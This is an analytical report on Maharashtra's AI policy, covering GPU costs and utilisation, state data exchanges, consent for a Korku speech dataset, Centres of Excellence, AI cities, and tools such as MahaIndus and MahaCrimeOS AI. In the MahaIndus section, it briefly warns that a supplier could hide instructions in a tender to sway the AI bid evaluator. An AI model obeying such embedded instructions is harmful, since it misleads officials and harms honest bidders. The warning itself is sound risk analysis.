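The operator first has to buy or rent the chips, and the contract has to name the chip model because the number of GPUs alone is a poor measure of capacity. A central government official gave example rates of Rs 168 an hour for AMD's MI300X and Rs 57 for Intel's Gaudi 2, in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The first rate is about three times the second, though each chip counts as one GPU. Capacity also depends on how the chips are connected. With 2,000 GPUs spread over ten sites, the state could run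 many small jobs but would struggle to train one large model, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange results.

The user then applies by describing the project, the data and the number of GPU-hours needed (a GPU-hour is one GPU held for one hour). Officials accept or refuse the application. Gujarat's criteria are technical feasibility, available capacity, whether the use is approved, and urgency. An accepted user normally gets an account with a quota.

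The user then submits jobs to a scheduler, a program that decides what runs when. Small jobs are easy to place, but a job that needs 512 GPUs at once has to wait until that many are free together. Meanwhile, the scheduler either leaves chips idle until enough are free or fills the gaps with short jobs. This is one reason no shared service reaches 100% use, and 70% is a fair planning figure for a busy one. A service that answers the public can't wait in a queue, so the operator has to reserve chips for it, even in the middle of the night when hardly anyone calls.

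Metering usually counts the GPUs that a user holds, even when they are idle. If an analyst reserves eight GPUs for 60 hours from Friday evening and the program crashes in the first ten minutes, the meter still records 480 GPU-hours, worth about Rs 67,000 at Rs 140 per GPU-hour. Unlike a startup that pays the bill, a department with free access may not notice, so a free service needs quotas, automatic shutdown of idle jobs, or at least a monthly statement of what the time would have cost.

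Announcements leave out support. A department without machine-learning engineers can't do much with a login to a bare server. It also needs ready-made software, storage, a way to move large files and someone to call for help. Many departments may not want GPUs. According to Open Magazine's *Maharashtra Puts AI to Work* (2026), Maharashtra is giving 2,500 officials access to Indus, a finished product from Sarvam AI for drafting and translating documents, which they can use without running computing jobs themselves.

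### What 2,000 GPUs amount to

A year has 8,760 hours, so 2,000 GPUs give 17.5 million GPU-hours at full use and about 12.3 million at 70%.

Users pay less for GPUs under the IndiaAI Mission than suppliers charge because the central government covers part of the bill. Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates* gives the subsidy as 40%. Companies bid to supply the GPUs, and after three rounds the lowest bids averaged nearly Rs 115 an hour, with about Rs 140 for Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for training large models, Business Standard reported in October. The average price to users was about Rs 65 in March 2026, according to Lokmat Times (2026), and the subsidised H100 price was Rs 92 in July 2025, according to Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission*. Outlook Business also reports the minister's older figure of about Rs 259 for the world market.

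| Rate per GPU-hour | 12.3 million hours | 17.5 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Rs 65, average subsidised price | Rs 80 crore | Rs 114 crore |
| Rs 92, subsidised H100 | Rs 113 crore | Rs 161 crore |
| Rs 115, average lowest bid | Rs 141 crore | Rs 201 crore |
| Rs 140, lowest bid for an H100 | Rs 172 crore | Rs 245 crore |
| Rs 259, world market (older figure) | Rs 318 crore | Rs 454 crore |

The right-hand column is the safer one for a state budget. If Maharashtra reserves 2,000 GPUs for its own users, it will probably pay for every hour, used or not. That would cost Rs 245 crore a year at the H100 bid price, almost as much as the state's one-off share of the startup venture fund. The cost per hour used would be Rs 200 if the machines are busy 70% of the time, and Rs 467 if they are busy 30% of the time.

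National demand suggests that Maharashtra may struggle to keep its planned GPUs busy. A senior official told Business Standard that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", and the central government is likely to encourage its suppliers to sell spare capacity abroad. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that a minister told Parliament in August that the mission had approved 237 projects and sanctioned 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU-hours for them. Maharashtra's planned machines could supply more than that in a year at 70% use. The average project received about 39,000 GPU-hours, so the state would need roughly 310 projects of that size every year to reach 70% use.

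Training a large language model from scratch takes far more computing power. In 2025 the central government allotted Sarvam AI 4,096 H100 GPUs for about six months to build Indian models. That is nearly 18 million GPU-hours, which Maharashtra's 2,000 GPUs would take about a year and a half to supply at 70% use, with no other users. The training itself may have used less, because the allotment is an upper limit and also has to cover experiments and failed runs. Sarvam has since released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

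Sarvam's allotment is also about twice the minister's total for all 237 projects, so that total presumably leaves out the companies building large models. The total is still the better guide to ordinary demand. Maharashtra's plan looks too small for training the state's own large models and rather large for helping departments adapt existing ones.

The national pool had 38,231 GPUs in March 2026, the latest exact count, and the central government is seeking bids for 10,000 more. Maharashtra's 2,000 GPUs would equal about 5% of the present pool, and Goa plans 100.

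### Owning, renting or using the national pool

Owning GPUs makes sense when the load is steady and the data are too sensitive to leave government premises, but it is the slowest route. The Indian data-centre company Yotta plans to spend $7.5 billion on a project with 95,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Compute Forecast's *Yotta's $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India's AI Race* (2026). That is about $79,000 per GPU, presumably including buildings, power equipment and networks. At that rate, and assuming Rs 90 to the dollar, 2,000 GPUs would cost roughly Rs 1,420 crore.

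Spread over five years, that is Rs 162 per chip for every hour, used or idle, before electricity and staff. The H100 bid price of Rs 140 is already lower. Against the older world-market rate of Rs 259, owning breaks even only if the machines are busy about 63% of the time. The comparison understates the value of owning in one respect, because Yotta's new chips should do much more work per hour than an H100, but an owner also risks the next generation of chips making the purchase look expensive. Electricity is a smaller expense. With cooling, 2,000 GPUs might draw 3 megawatts, which would cost around Rs 20 crore a year at Rs 8 a unit.

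Renting from a cloud company lets the state start with 100 GPUs and add more when the queue grows. The data could also stay in Maharashtra, because some of the mission's approved suppliers run GPUs in Mumbai and Navi Mumbai, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*. The drawbacks are the commercial price, dependence on one supplier's software and the work of moving elsewhere when the contract ends. A long contract lowers the price, but the state again risks paying for GPUs that sit idle. The central government has accepted that risk in its latest bidding round, in which it will buy five years of GPU time from the winners and allocate it as people apply.

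The national pool is the cheapest choice for a user and the only one open today. Lokmat Times reported that of the 190 projects the mission had approved by March, 78 came from government entities and 46 from startups and MSMEs. A Maharashtra department or startup can therefore apply now, but central officials, rather than the state, decide which projects qualify and how long they wait. Research groups can also use the National Supercomputing Mission, whose 40 machines serve research and academic institutions, according to Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026). The central government has also ordered a large AI computer for a government data centre in Delhi, but it is not yet in service.

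A new state service has to offer something that the national one doesn't. If Maharashtra followed Gujarat and charged startups actual cost plus 7%, and that cost were the full bid price, a startup would pay about Rs 150 an hour for an H100, compared with Rs 92 through the central scheme. It would choose the state service only for faster approval, better help or access to state data. Maharashtra should send its first users to the national pool, rent machines for those with sensitive data or permanent services, and buy machines only after a year of meter readings shows steady use.

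### The State AI Data Exchange and AIKosh

State data may be the stronger attraction. People could find and use the planned language datasets through the exchange, which the state intends to link to the national platform, AIKosh.

AIKosh held 7,541 datasets and 273 models in February 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau. By December 2025 it had 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads, or between two and three downloads per user and fewer than four per dataset. A few popular datasets probably account for many of the downloads, in which case most of the catalogue is rarely downloaded. The platform also has a secure sandbox, a closed environment for working with data, according to Daily Excelsior's *GPUs will be available at Rs 67/hr on IndiaAI compute portal*.

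The government has not explained how the link would work. In the simplest version, AIKosh would list the state's datasets and send users to Maharashtra's site. The state could instead upload copies, which would be convenient for users, but two offices would have to correct every error. A fuller link would let someone with an AIKosh account request restricted data and analyse it in a sandbox without downloading a copy. Hospital records or tax data could be shared only through a link like this.

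National language projects such as Bhashini already cover Marathi, which has more than 80 million speakers and is one of the 22 languages listed in the Eighth Schedule of India's Constitution. More ordinary Marathi text would add little, but recordings of dialects, vocabulary from courts and land records, and old government files would add more. The Centre of Excellence for Marathi language and culture planned in Maharashtra's policy could collect this material, but the state has not announced who will.

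Much less is available for tribal languages. In 2025, the central tribal affairs ministry launched Adi Vaani, a translation tool whose first languages included Bhili and Gondi, both spoken in Maharashtra. The state should check what it can reuse before it pays for new recordings.

### One dataset, from recording to release

About 700,000 people in Maharashtra and Madhya Pradesh speak Korku, many of them in the Melghat hills. Suppose Maharashtra's health department wants a telephone service that recognizes spoken Korku, and commissions 200 hours of recorded speech.

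The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covers digital data about anyone who can be identified, including a voice recording with a name or phone number attached. The rules of November 2025 gave organisations 18 months to prepare, so most of the duties below should take effect in May 2027. Digital India, the central government's digital programme, still listed "readiness" workshops on the Act for late November 2026. A project that starts now will still hold its recordings when the duties begin, so it should meet those duties from the start.

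**Collection.** Before recording begins, the department decides what speech it needs: women and men, several age groups, different villages, and both poor phone lines and quiet rooms. Under the Act, consent covers only the data necessary for the stated purpose. The team may need a speaker's age band and district, but it has no reason to collect an Aadhaar (national identity) number. The Act treats everyone under 18 as a child and requires verifiable consent from a parent, so many projects will record only adults. The resulting system may then recognise children's speech poorly, which is a real drawback in a health service.

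Each speaker must receive a notice explaining what data will be collected, why, and how to withdraw consent or complain. Consent must be free, specific, informed and unconditional, and the speaker must give it through a clear action. The Act requires the organisation to offer the notice in English or any of the 22 Eighth Schedule languages, which do not include Korku. A team could comply with a Marathi form that an elderly Korku speaker can't read, so it should also explain the terms aloud in Korku and record the answer. Nurses should not collect consent from patients waiting for treatment, who may think they will lose their place if they refuse.

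The state can process some data without consent, for example to provide a benefit or service. That exception would help justify processing data to run the telephone line, but it is a much weaker basis for publishing callers' voices for companies to train models on.

**Anonymisation.** The team removes phone numbers and the names of people and small villages, and identifies each speaker by a code. Voices are harder to anonymise. Software can disguise them, but heavy disguise also removes the features of speech that the dataset is meant to capture, and in a small community neighbours may recognise a speaker from the story alone. The Act does not cover data that nobody can trace to a person, but undisguised speech will rarely meet that standard.

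Speakers may withdraw consent at any time, and the department must then normally erase their data. To find the right recordings, it needs a list that matches codes to names, and the recordings are not anonymous while that list exists. One workable compromise is to allow several months for withdrawals, publish the recordings, and then destroy the list. The notice must warn speakers that nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

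To label the recordings, Korku speakers listen to them and write down the words. An hour of speech can take six to ten hours to transcribe, so 200 hours of recordings could take 2,000 hours. Two people should transcribe a sample independently, because disagreements show where the spelling rules are unclear. If a contractor does this work, the Act requires a valid contract and leaves the department responsible for how the contractor handles the data. The department should therefore do the first round of anonymisation before sending out the files.

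**Release.** The department publishes the recordings with a description of who is in them, the known gaps, a version number and a licence. If the voices are still identifiable, it should offer them in a sandbox or to approved users only. The Act exempts research and statistics that follow prescribed standards and do not lead to decisions about particular people. A university study of Korku speech could qualify, but a company's commercial voice product might not. If the data leak, the department must tell the Data Protection Board and every affected person, and the penalty for inadequate security can reach Rs 250 crore.

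The Act protects each speaker but gives the Korku community no collective say over who uses its language. The state could give the community one, for example by consulting village assemblies and publishing a list of the licences it grants.

Computing is cheap compared with the rest of the work. Adapting an existing speech model to 200 hours of recorded Korku might take eight GPUs one day, or 192 GPU-hours. At Rs 140 per GPU-hour, that costs about Rs 27,000, which is less than the transcribers' wages for a month.

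### Where data exchanges stall

Telangana, Maharashtra's south-eastern neighbour, is the obvious comparison. It launched a farm-data exchange in 2023, beginning with one district, and a general one called TGDeX in July 2025. At the TGDeX launch, officials announced several hundred datasets and a goal of 2,000 within five years. These numbers measure how much data is supplied, but public accounts of the exchange don't include downloads, active users or products built with the data, so outsiders can't tell whether it has succeeded. A state can also raise its dataset count without adding data, by splitting one spreadsheet into 33 district files.

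Data exchanges tend to stall first inside government departments. An official who releases a dataset takes the blame if it contains a patient's name and gets little credit if a startup builds something useful with it. Waiting is safer, and officials can justify it by citing uncertainty about data protection law. The records may also be scans, or each office may spell the same village's name differently. Cleaning them takes money, and launch budgets often cover only the website.

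Disputes over money can also stop a plan. In February 2022 the central IT ministry published a draft policy that would have let agencies charge for some government data. Critics objected that the government would profit from citizens' information, and the ministry replaced the draft within months. Maharashtra will need to decide early whether companies pay for data and, if so, whether the department that cleaned it keeps any of the income.

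Maharashtra's 2025 farming policy, MahaAgri-AI, already provides for an agricultural data exchange. If that exchange and the 2026 policy's data platform have separate logins and licences, a startup working on crop insurance will have to apply twice for the weather, land and loan data it needs to use together.

Maharashtra could avoid the worst of this by first asking hospitals, banks and startups which 20 datasets they would use, instead of starting with a dataset count. It could also name an official responsible for each dataset and publish how many access requests it receives, how many it grants and how long they take.

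## What would count as a finished centre or AI city

In its policy, Maharashtra also promises six Centres of Excellence for AI research and applications, and five AI Innovation Cities. These are harder to check than GPUs or datasets, because a minister can inaugurate a centre before it has any staff, and a government can rename an old business park an "AI city" without changing anything else about it.

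The six centres are for health, agriculture, education, urban development, Marathi language and culture, and finance and revenue, according to Hindusthan Samachar. A month after the cabinet approved them, Fadnavis said the state "wants to establish" them, News On AIR reported. In early December, none of the six had a confirmed host, address or budget.

### What a centre does and who runs it

"Centre of Excellence" has no legal definition in India, so the name can cover a large laboratory, a startup programme or an office with three employees. An AI centre typically takes a problem from a government department or an industry, collects data, builds a tool and tests it with its intended users. Many also train people and help startups find their first customers.

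Universities host the largest centres. In October 2024 the central government announced three national centres, for health, agriculture and sustainable cities, and approved Rs 990 crore for them, according to the Ministry of Education's *Shri Dharmendra Pradhan announces 3 Centres of Excellence in AI* (2024). Leading educational institutions were to run them in consortium with companies and startups, according to the ministry's *Shri Dharmendra Pradhan to announce 3 AI* (2024), published the day before. TelecomLive's *MeitY seeks proposals for establishing AI centres in states* names the hosts as the Indian Institutes of Technology in Delhi, Ropar and Kanpur, and says the money came from the Union Budget for 2023-24. The government therefore took about 20 months to name hosts after the budget speech. At that pace, Maharashtra would name hosts for its six centres around the end of 2027.

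State centres under the IndiaAI Mission are much smaller and have more varied hosts. Kerala is to have two, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Kerala to host two AI CoE under India AI Mission* (2026). Its startup agency will set up one in Kochi for AI in biology, and Digital University Kerala will run a general one in Thiruvananthapuram. Karnataka chose the software association Nasscom as its industry partner and a Bengaluru site owned by the state electronics company, according to *Karnataka approves setting up of Rs 200 million AI CoE at Bengaluru*.

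Each of these centres has a budget of Rs 20 crore, which in Karnataka has to cover four years, or Rs 5 crore a year. If half of that goes on engineers' salaries at Rs 25 lakh a year each, the centre can employ ten engineers, with the rest left for a director, a few programme managers, equipment and grants. Ten engineers can adapt existing models and put two or three tools into service, but they can't do the work of a national centre, which has Rs 330 crore on average.

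Three of Maharashtra's six fields already have national centres, so the state should be careful not to duplicate their work. A small state centre for health or agriculture would do best to test the national centre's tools in local hospitals or on local farms. The Marathi centre has a stronger case for doing original work because Maharashtra has more reason than anyone else to pay for it.

### Measuring what comes out

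Governments usually measure these centres by their activity. Delhi expects its two planned centres to support nearly 100 startups, train more than 7,000 people and generate over 1,000 jobs in four years, according to Elets eGov's *Delhi to set up 2 AI centres of excellence targeting 100 startups* (2026). Delhi is ahead of Maharashtra in having targets at all, but it could easily meet these on paper. It could count a startup as supported after one afternoon workshop, or 7,000 people as trained after a two-hour webinar.

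A more useful test is whether anyone outside the centre uses what it made, and whether it works. The accounts of Maharashtra's policy include no measures for judging the six centres, so the examples below are only suggestions.

| Field | A product the centre might make | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis | Cases it misses, and district hospitals still using it after a year |
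| Agriculture | Pest warnings by phone | Share of warnings that field inspections confirm |
| Education | A reading test for Marathi-speaking pupils | Agreement with teachers' own assessments |
| Urban development | Flood forecasts for individual wards | Floods forecast in time, and false alarms |
| Marathi language and culture | Speech recognition for dialects | Errors per 100 words on a public test set |
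| Finance and revenue | A system that flags suspicious tax returns | Share of flagged returns in which officials find a real error |

A centre should get credit only for its own work. Maharashtra's agriculture department already has a platform, MahaVISTAAR-AI, that gives farmers crop advice and weather information, and the state uses AI to approve building plans and detect healthcare fraud, News On AIR reported in May. A centre that opens next year should not count these systems among its achievements, because they were in use before it opened.

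### From the Microsoft agreement to the Rs 24 crore

The current plans follow an earlier promise of three centres. On 1 April 2025, a year before the AI policy, Maharashtra signed a memorandum of understanding with Microsoft, according to The Week's *Maharashtra govt signs MoU with Microsoft of AI technology in administration* (2025). Such memorandums generally record an intention and don't oblige either side to spend money. Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra To Get AI Centres In Mumbai, Pune & Nagpur* describes the plan for each city:

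- **Mumbai:** a Centre for Geospatial Analytics in the chief secretary's office, to help officials use satellite images and maps in their decisions.
- **Pune:** a Forensic Research and AI Centre, to help with criminal investigations and the management of evidence.
- **Nagpur:** a centre for enforcement, vigilance and administrative reform, built on MARVEL, a state company that develops AI for law enforcement.

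The Bridge Chronicle's *IBM to Establish Three AI Centres in Mumbai, Pune, and Nagpur* names IBM as the company setting up centres in the same cities, also for governance, forensics and geographic data. The Week's agency report, which draws on the official release, names Microsoft, so The Bridge Chronicle probably has the wrong company. The state may also have an agreement with IBM, but it would be strange to order the same three centres twice.

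The partnership with Microsoft has produced at least one system, MahaCrimeOS AI, which digitises criminal investigations and helps police analyse evidence and prepare documents. The Pune centre was meant to do similar work, but News On AIR's account doesn't link the software to any of the three centres. Maharashtra may have got a useful product from the agreement without opening the centres it announced.

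Prahaar reported the next set on 4 December 2026: three centres in Navi Mumbai, Pune and Nagpur, with Rs 24 crore for them. The hosts, partners, division of the money and timetable are unconfirmed. The government's order is worth obtaining because it should list the recipients.

The Rs 24 crore may be a state's share of the cost of three centres funded jointly with the central government. TelecomLive reported that the central government has been asking states to propose centres so that it can release funds for them, and its 58 approved centres are joint projects with state governments and industry. In Delhi and Karnataka, the central IT ministry pays 40% of the Rs 20 crore for each centre, the state pays 40% and partners pay 20%. Under that split, a state would pay Rs 8 crore for one centre and Rs 24 crore for three.

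The most likely explanation is that Maharashtra has approved its contribution to three centres in the central scheme. Their combined budget would then be Rs 60 crore, with Rs 24 crore each from the state and the central ministry and Rs 12 crore from partners. This is inferred from the arithmetic, and no known official statement confirms it. Three centres would be plausible, since Kerala, Delhi and Tamil Nadu have two each. But if the state's Rs 24 crore is the whole budget, each centre would have Rs 8 crore, or Rs 2 crore a year over four years, enough for little more than a small project team.

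These are probably not the Microsoft centres under a new announcement. Pune and Nagpur appear in both plans, but Navi Mumbai is a separate city across the harbour from Mumbai, and a centre there would not be in the chief secretary's office. The Microsoft centres were also meant to serve the government, while centres in the central scheme mostly serve startups and trainees. It is unclear whether the three centres count towards the policy's six. The policy lists its centres by field and the December report lists them by city, so each of the three could easily take one of the six fields. The order would settle this if it assigned fields to the cities.

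In October 2026 the state launched CM-SRISTHI, a five-year research scheme for higher education that will create a separate set of Centres of Excellence at major institutions, as Mhamunkar reported in *Maharashtra Launches 'CM-SRISTHI' Scheme To Boost AI, Quantum Computing, Semiconductors*. Even without these university centres, the announcements could add up to twelve AI centres, but there may be only six if the state counts the same centre under several programmes.

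### Five cities, zones or regions

No place has been publicly identified as one of the five AI Innovation Cities, and the number of cities is also uncertain. On the evening of the cabinet meeting, News On AIR reported "five AI innovation cities". Fuller accounts describe AI cities in five places, each of which could contain one city or several. Hindusthan Samachar calls these places innovation zones, Mhamunkar calls them clusters, and News On AIR called them areas the next day. By May, Fadnavis was referring to "AI Innovation Regions", and his reported remarks did not include a number.

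Some of this may be due to translation. The Marathi word *kshetra*, for example, can mean an area, a zone, a region or a field. But the choice of word matters to anyone deciding where to rent an office, because it could refer to three very different things.

A new town needs land, water, roads, housing and a planning authority, and would take well over a decade to build. A zone needs a legal boundary and some rule that applies only inside it, such as faster building permits, reserved electricity or cheaper plots. A label needs only a press release, so the state could call Hinjawadi, the large IT park outside Pune, an AI Innovation City without changing anything for the companies there.

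The five AI cities are very unlikely to be new towns. Even if the policy's whole Rs 10,000 crore target went into them, they would get an average of Rs 2,000 crore each, which is less than the cost of a large data centre. They are much more likely to be zones or labels. To find out which, a company can ask the department for a map and a list of the benefits available only inside the boundary. If neither exists, the name is no reason to locate there, and the company can choose on rent, power and staff.

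### The innovation city at Navi Mumbai

One project does have a location. Mathew reports in *Maharashtra bets on AI with M-Hub, innovation centre in Navi Mumbai* that in March 2025 the state planned a 330-acre innovation centre in Navi Mumbai, along with a startup facility called M-Hub. The state wanted to catch up with Bengaluru and Hyderabad, whose startup scenes had outgrown Mumbai's.

By September 2026 the Maharashtra government planned to build a 300-acre Innovation City near Navi Mumbai's airport with the Tata Group, one of India's largest conglomerates. The two have announced an $11 billion investment. Kaustubh Dhavse, the chief minister's adviser on investment, said the government was still working on a roadmap with deadlines, according to Bhagwat in *Maharashtra Govt, Tata Group Work On Time-Bound Roadmap*. The Innovation City is almost certainly a later form of the 2025 project,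 though its purpose seems to have shifted. The first description focused mainly on startups, while the new one lists AI data centres, high-performance computing, semiconductor work and multinational companies' capability centres.

The AI city would cover 300 acres, or about 1.2 square kilometres, which is the size of a big business park rather than a city. Its $11 billion investment is about Rs 99,000 crore at Rs 90 to the dollar, nearly ten times the investment target of the whole AI policy. A 20% capital subsidy on that sum would cost the state almost Rs 20,000 crore, so ministers will presumably need to negotiate separate terms for the project.

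It is also unclear whether the Tata project is one of the five AI Innovation Cities. Bhagwat mentions the AI Innovation Regions as part of the state's wider strategy but does not place the project in one of them. The project's name suggests a connection, and officials may well count it as one of the five later, since that would give them one city with a site and an investor.

Progress should be fairly easy to follow from outside. The $11 billion announcement does not commit anyone to build. The government would first have to allot the land and sign a binding agreement with a particular Tata company. A development of this size then normally needs environmental clearance, and the applications are public.

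### Six things to ask for

The same six tests work for a centre and for a city:

- **Site:** a street address or plot numbers, with the operator in possession.
- **Budget:** an approved sum, the years it covers, who pays, and how much they have released.
- **Operator:** a named organisation with a signed agreement and a full-time head.
- **Opening date:** a published date and, once it has passed, regular working hours.
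- **Tenants or users:** the companies that have moved in, or the number of outsiders who used the place in the last three months.
- **Published output:** a tool in service, a dataset, a paper or test results that a stranger can inspect.

A project with a site, a budget and an operator is only under way, because all three can exist on paper. It is open when outsiders use it. A centre should count as finished when it has also published something that works, and an AI city when tenants have moved in on terms they would not have had elsewhere.

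These standards are modest. Karnataka's centre had a site, a budget and a partner when the state approved it. *AI Centre of Excellence Launched to Boost Andhra Pradesh's DeepTech Ecosystem* (Ilyas, 2026) reported that Andhra Pradesh launched a centre in July 2026, but a launch alone would not pass the tests for users and output. The table applies the tests to Maharashtra in early December 2026.

| Promise | Site | Budget | Operator | Opening date | Tenants or users | Published output |
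|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Centres of Excellence | None confirmed | None confirmed | None confirmed | None confirmed | None known | None known |
| Microsoft centres of 2025 | Three cities; an office only for Mumbai | None reported | MARVEL in Nagpur; others unclear | None reported | None reported | MahaCrimeOS AI, not linked to a centre |
| Centres in Navi Mumbai, Pune and Nagpur | Three cities; addresses unconfirmed | Rs 24 crore | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | None yet | None yet |
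| Five AI Innovation Cities | None named | None reported | None reported | None reported | None known | None known |
| Navi Mumbai Innovation City | 300 acres near the airport | $11 billion announced | State and Tata Group; no operating company named | Roadmap in preparation | None reported | None reported |

The Nagpur centre in the Microsoft plan is probably the closest to real work, because it could build on MARVEL, which already exists. The Executive Committee is the body to ask about the six centres. Its first quarterly review should come by about the end of January 2027, and it would be reasonable to expect a list of the six hosts and their addresses then.

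## How government departments are to choose and check AI systems

Maharashtra's departments are already using AI without waiting for the centres. Officials draft notes with it, police near Nagpur use it to build cybercrime cases, and farmers can ask it about weather and crop prices. The policy's only compulsory check on departments is a yearly AI readiness audit, and the government has not published what the audit will examine.

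The 50 planned AI tools and use cases are meant for industries and businesses, according to the minister's statement in The Hitavada, so a department should not expect to choose its software from that list. The planned AI agents are for the administration, and Shelar said they would simplify dealings between citizens and officials. The reported statement does not specify whether these agents would only answer questions or also fill in and submit forms. Submitting forms carries more risk, because a wrong application becomes a government record, while a citizen can check a wrong answer with an official.

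### The yearly readiness audit

In early December 2026 the policy's permanent framework for ethical AI was still unpublished. The audit had no published criteria, no named auditor and no known duty to publish the results. The October order was a natural place to set these out, but the three committees' duties, as Free Press Journal reports them, do not include the audit. Department heads can't yet tell whether an outside expert or their own staff will do the audit. No department has missed a deadline. If the year runs from cabinet approval, the first round of audits is due by the end of April 2027.

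Other rules may arrive sooner. On 30 June the junior home minister, Yogesh Kadam, promised the state assembly an expert committee on standard procedures for using AI, according to Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra Govt To Set Up Expert Panel Within 30 Days* (2026). Kadam said the government would form the committee within 30 days and the committee would report within four to six months, so the report should arrive by the end of January 2027. It will go to the central government as advice on national policy. Kadam did not say whether Maharashtra's own departments would have to follow it.

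*Maharashtra Forms AI Governance Committee To Transform Higher & Technical Education System* (Mhamunkar, 2026) reports that the higher and technical education department has its own ten-member committee, whose tasks include ethical guidelines. The department formed it in September, seven months after approving an AI purchase for data analysis and dashboards. According to The Week's *Maharashtra govt to procure AI infrastructure for higher technical education department* (2026), a project committee approved the proposal, and the next day a government resolution sanctioned Rs 22 lakh a year, to be spent through GeM, the government's online marketplace. These approvals establish who may spend the money and how, but they don't show how often the product makes mistakes.

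### Why a ready department can still do harm

To be ready for AI, a department needs records that a computer can use, staff who understand the tools, and systems that can exchange data. Maharashtra is working on all of these. The cabinet has approved a separate electronics, IT and AI department with a cadre of 427 technology posts, according to Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra Cabinet Approves Dedicated Department of Electronics, IT and AI*, and another 389 technical workers are to come from outside agencies. Swarnim Pradesh reported in October that the state had also created more than one crore "Maha IDs" for citizens and was connecting departments' databases.

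To judge whether an AI system is safe and fair, the department has to know how often it is wrong, whether its errors fall mainly on one group, and how the people it affects can get a wrong result reversed.

Fadnavis expects the connected databases to help identify people who receive benefits they are not entitled to. Suppose a scheme has 1 million recipients, of whom 20,000 are ineligible, and an AI system correctly flags 90% of the ineligible recipients but wrongly flags 3% of the eligible ones.

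- **Correctly flagged:** 90% of 20,000 is 18,000 people.
- **Wrongly flagged:** 3% of 980,000 is 29,400 people.
- **Share of flags that are wrong:** 29,400 out of 47,400, or 62%.

The system is right about 97% of all recipients, but most of the people it flags are entitled to their money. If officials stop payments before investigating, 29,400 eligible people lose their income. Many of them may have names that are spelled differently in two databases, which is more likely for migrants, married women and speakers of minority languages. This could happen even in a department with well-maintained servers, trained staff and a perfect readiness score.

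Officials in Telangana cancelled families' ration cards with the help of a system that linked state databases. Some of the families turned out to be eligible, and in 2022 the Supreme Court ordered field checks.

### The Sarvam AI contract

In August 2026 a committee under Maharashtra's chief secretary approved Rs 11.26 crore over two years for products from Sarvam AI. Most of the money is for Indus, a drafting and translation tool for 2,500 officials. It can also prepare replies to right-to-information requests. Officials can use it to research past policies and search scanned records, according to Sarvam AI's *Sarvam partners with the Government of Maharashtra to deploy Indus*.

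Outlook Business gives enough of the prices to rebuild the first-year budget:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | 2,500 users at Rs 1,200 a month | Rs 3.60 crore |
| Professional services | One-time fee | Rs 0.50 crore |
| Setup staff | Three months | Rs 0.42 crore |
| Platform maintenance | One year | Rs 0.25 crore |
| Goods and services tax | Assumed at 18% | Rs 0.86 crore |
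| **Total** | | **Rs 5.63 crore** |

The total matches the approved first-year figure. The two-year budget is exactly double, which is odd because the Rs 1,200 price lasts only 12 months and the standard price is Rs 2,500. At the standard price, the second year would cost about Rs 9.1 crore even without the one-time fees, and the two years would total nearly Rs 14.8 crore. Without a new discount, the state's budget would pay for only about 1,500 users in the second year. The department should resolve this shortfall well before the first year ends, while officials can still go back to their old way of working.

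Fadnavis launched the MahaIndus platform, developed with Sarvam, on 28 October. It is presumably the Maharashtra version of Indus. Swarnim Pradesh reports that government data will stay in India and that nobody will use it to train models. These terms are good for confidentiality but don't affect whether the platform's answers are correct.

The platform's features carry different risks. An official can easily correct a clumsy email summary. The "GR Expert", which finds old government orders and traces later changes to them, could miss an amendment and lead an official to apply a rule that no longer exists. The bid evaluator, which compares tenders, needs the most care because suppliers will learn to write for the software, and one could hide instructions to it in a document. Sarvam may itself bid for state contracts, and officials should not use its tool to compare those bids. An official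 who has read the tender should give losing bidders the reasons for the decision.

No results of the deployment had been reported by early December. At the launch, Fadnavis told departments that building digital systems was not enough and that they had to start using them. The simplest measure to publish would be the number of weekly users. The first-year cost is about Rs 1,900 per user per month if all 2,500 officials use the platform, but about Rs 9,400 if only 500 do.

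The AI agent that phones tuberculosis patients has a one-month trial and costs Rs 6 lakh to develop. Calls cost Rs 3 a minute, so 10,000 three-minute calls would add only Rs 90,000. The trial includes an analysis of call quality, which can show whether patients understood the calls. Standard tuberculosis treatment takes about six months, so the trial is too short to show whether the calls helped patients finish it.

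### Police software

MahaCrimeOS AI is MARVEL's best-documented product. It takes complaints as PDFs, audio, images or handwritten notes, extracts the details, suggests the next steps in an investigation and drafts letters to banks and phone companies. The Hyderabad company CyberEye built it on Microsoft's cloud, with AI models from OpenAI. Public accounts do not include its price.

Police around Nagpur began using it in April 2025. Lim's article for Microsoft, *A race against time*, describes a fraud in which money passed through more than 40 banks. The investigating officer expected the inquiries to take two to three months by hand, but they took about a week. The officer now handles seven or eight cases a month instead of one. The victim had lost more than Rs 30 lakh, of which police had recovered about Rs 8 lakh.

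That officer was probably not typical. *Maharashtra to Roll Out MahaCrimeOS AI Across 1,100 Police Stations*, published by Particle.news, cites official figures showing that the pilot had covered 23 stations, 127 trained officers and 261 cases by December 2025. That is about two cases per trained officer in roughly eight months, whereas one officer at the pace in Microsoft's article would have handled around 60. Officials also reported that investigations took up to 80% less time, which is a best case rather than an average.

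Some saving is easy to believe, since much of the work is copying details into letters. But the published figures don't include an error rate. If the software misreads one digit of an account number, a bank could freeze a stranger's savings. MARVEL could easily check for such errors by having officers compare 200 of the drafted letters with the original complaints.

In December 2025 the state decided to extend the system to all 1,100 police stations, according to Outlook Business' *Maharashtra Rolls Out Microsoft-Powered MahaCrimeOS AI to All 1,100 Police Stations*. The article describes a future rollout, although its headline suggests the rollout has already happened. Microsoft's *Safeguarding Society with Visionary AI Leadership* also describes statewide use as a plan and puts the number of pilot stations at 25.

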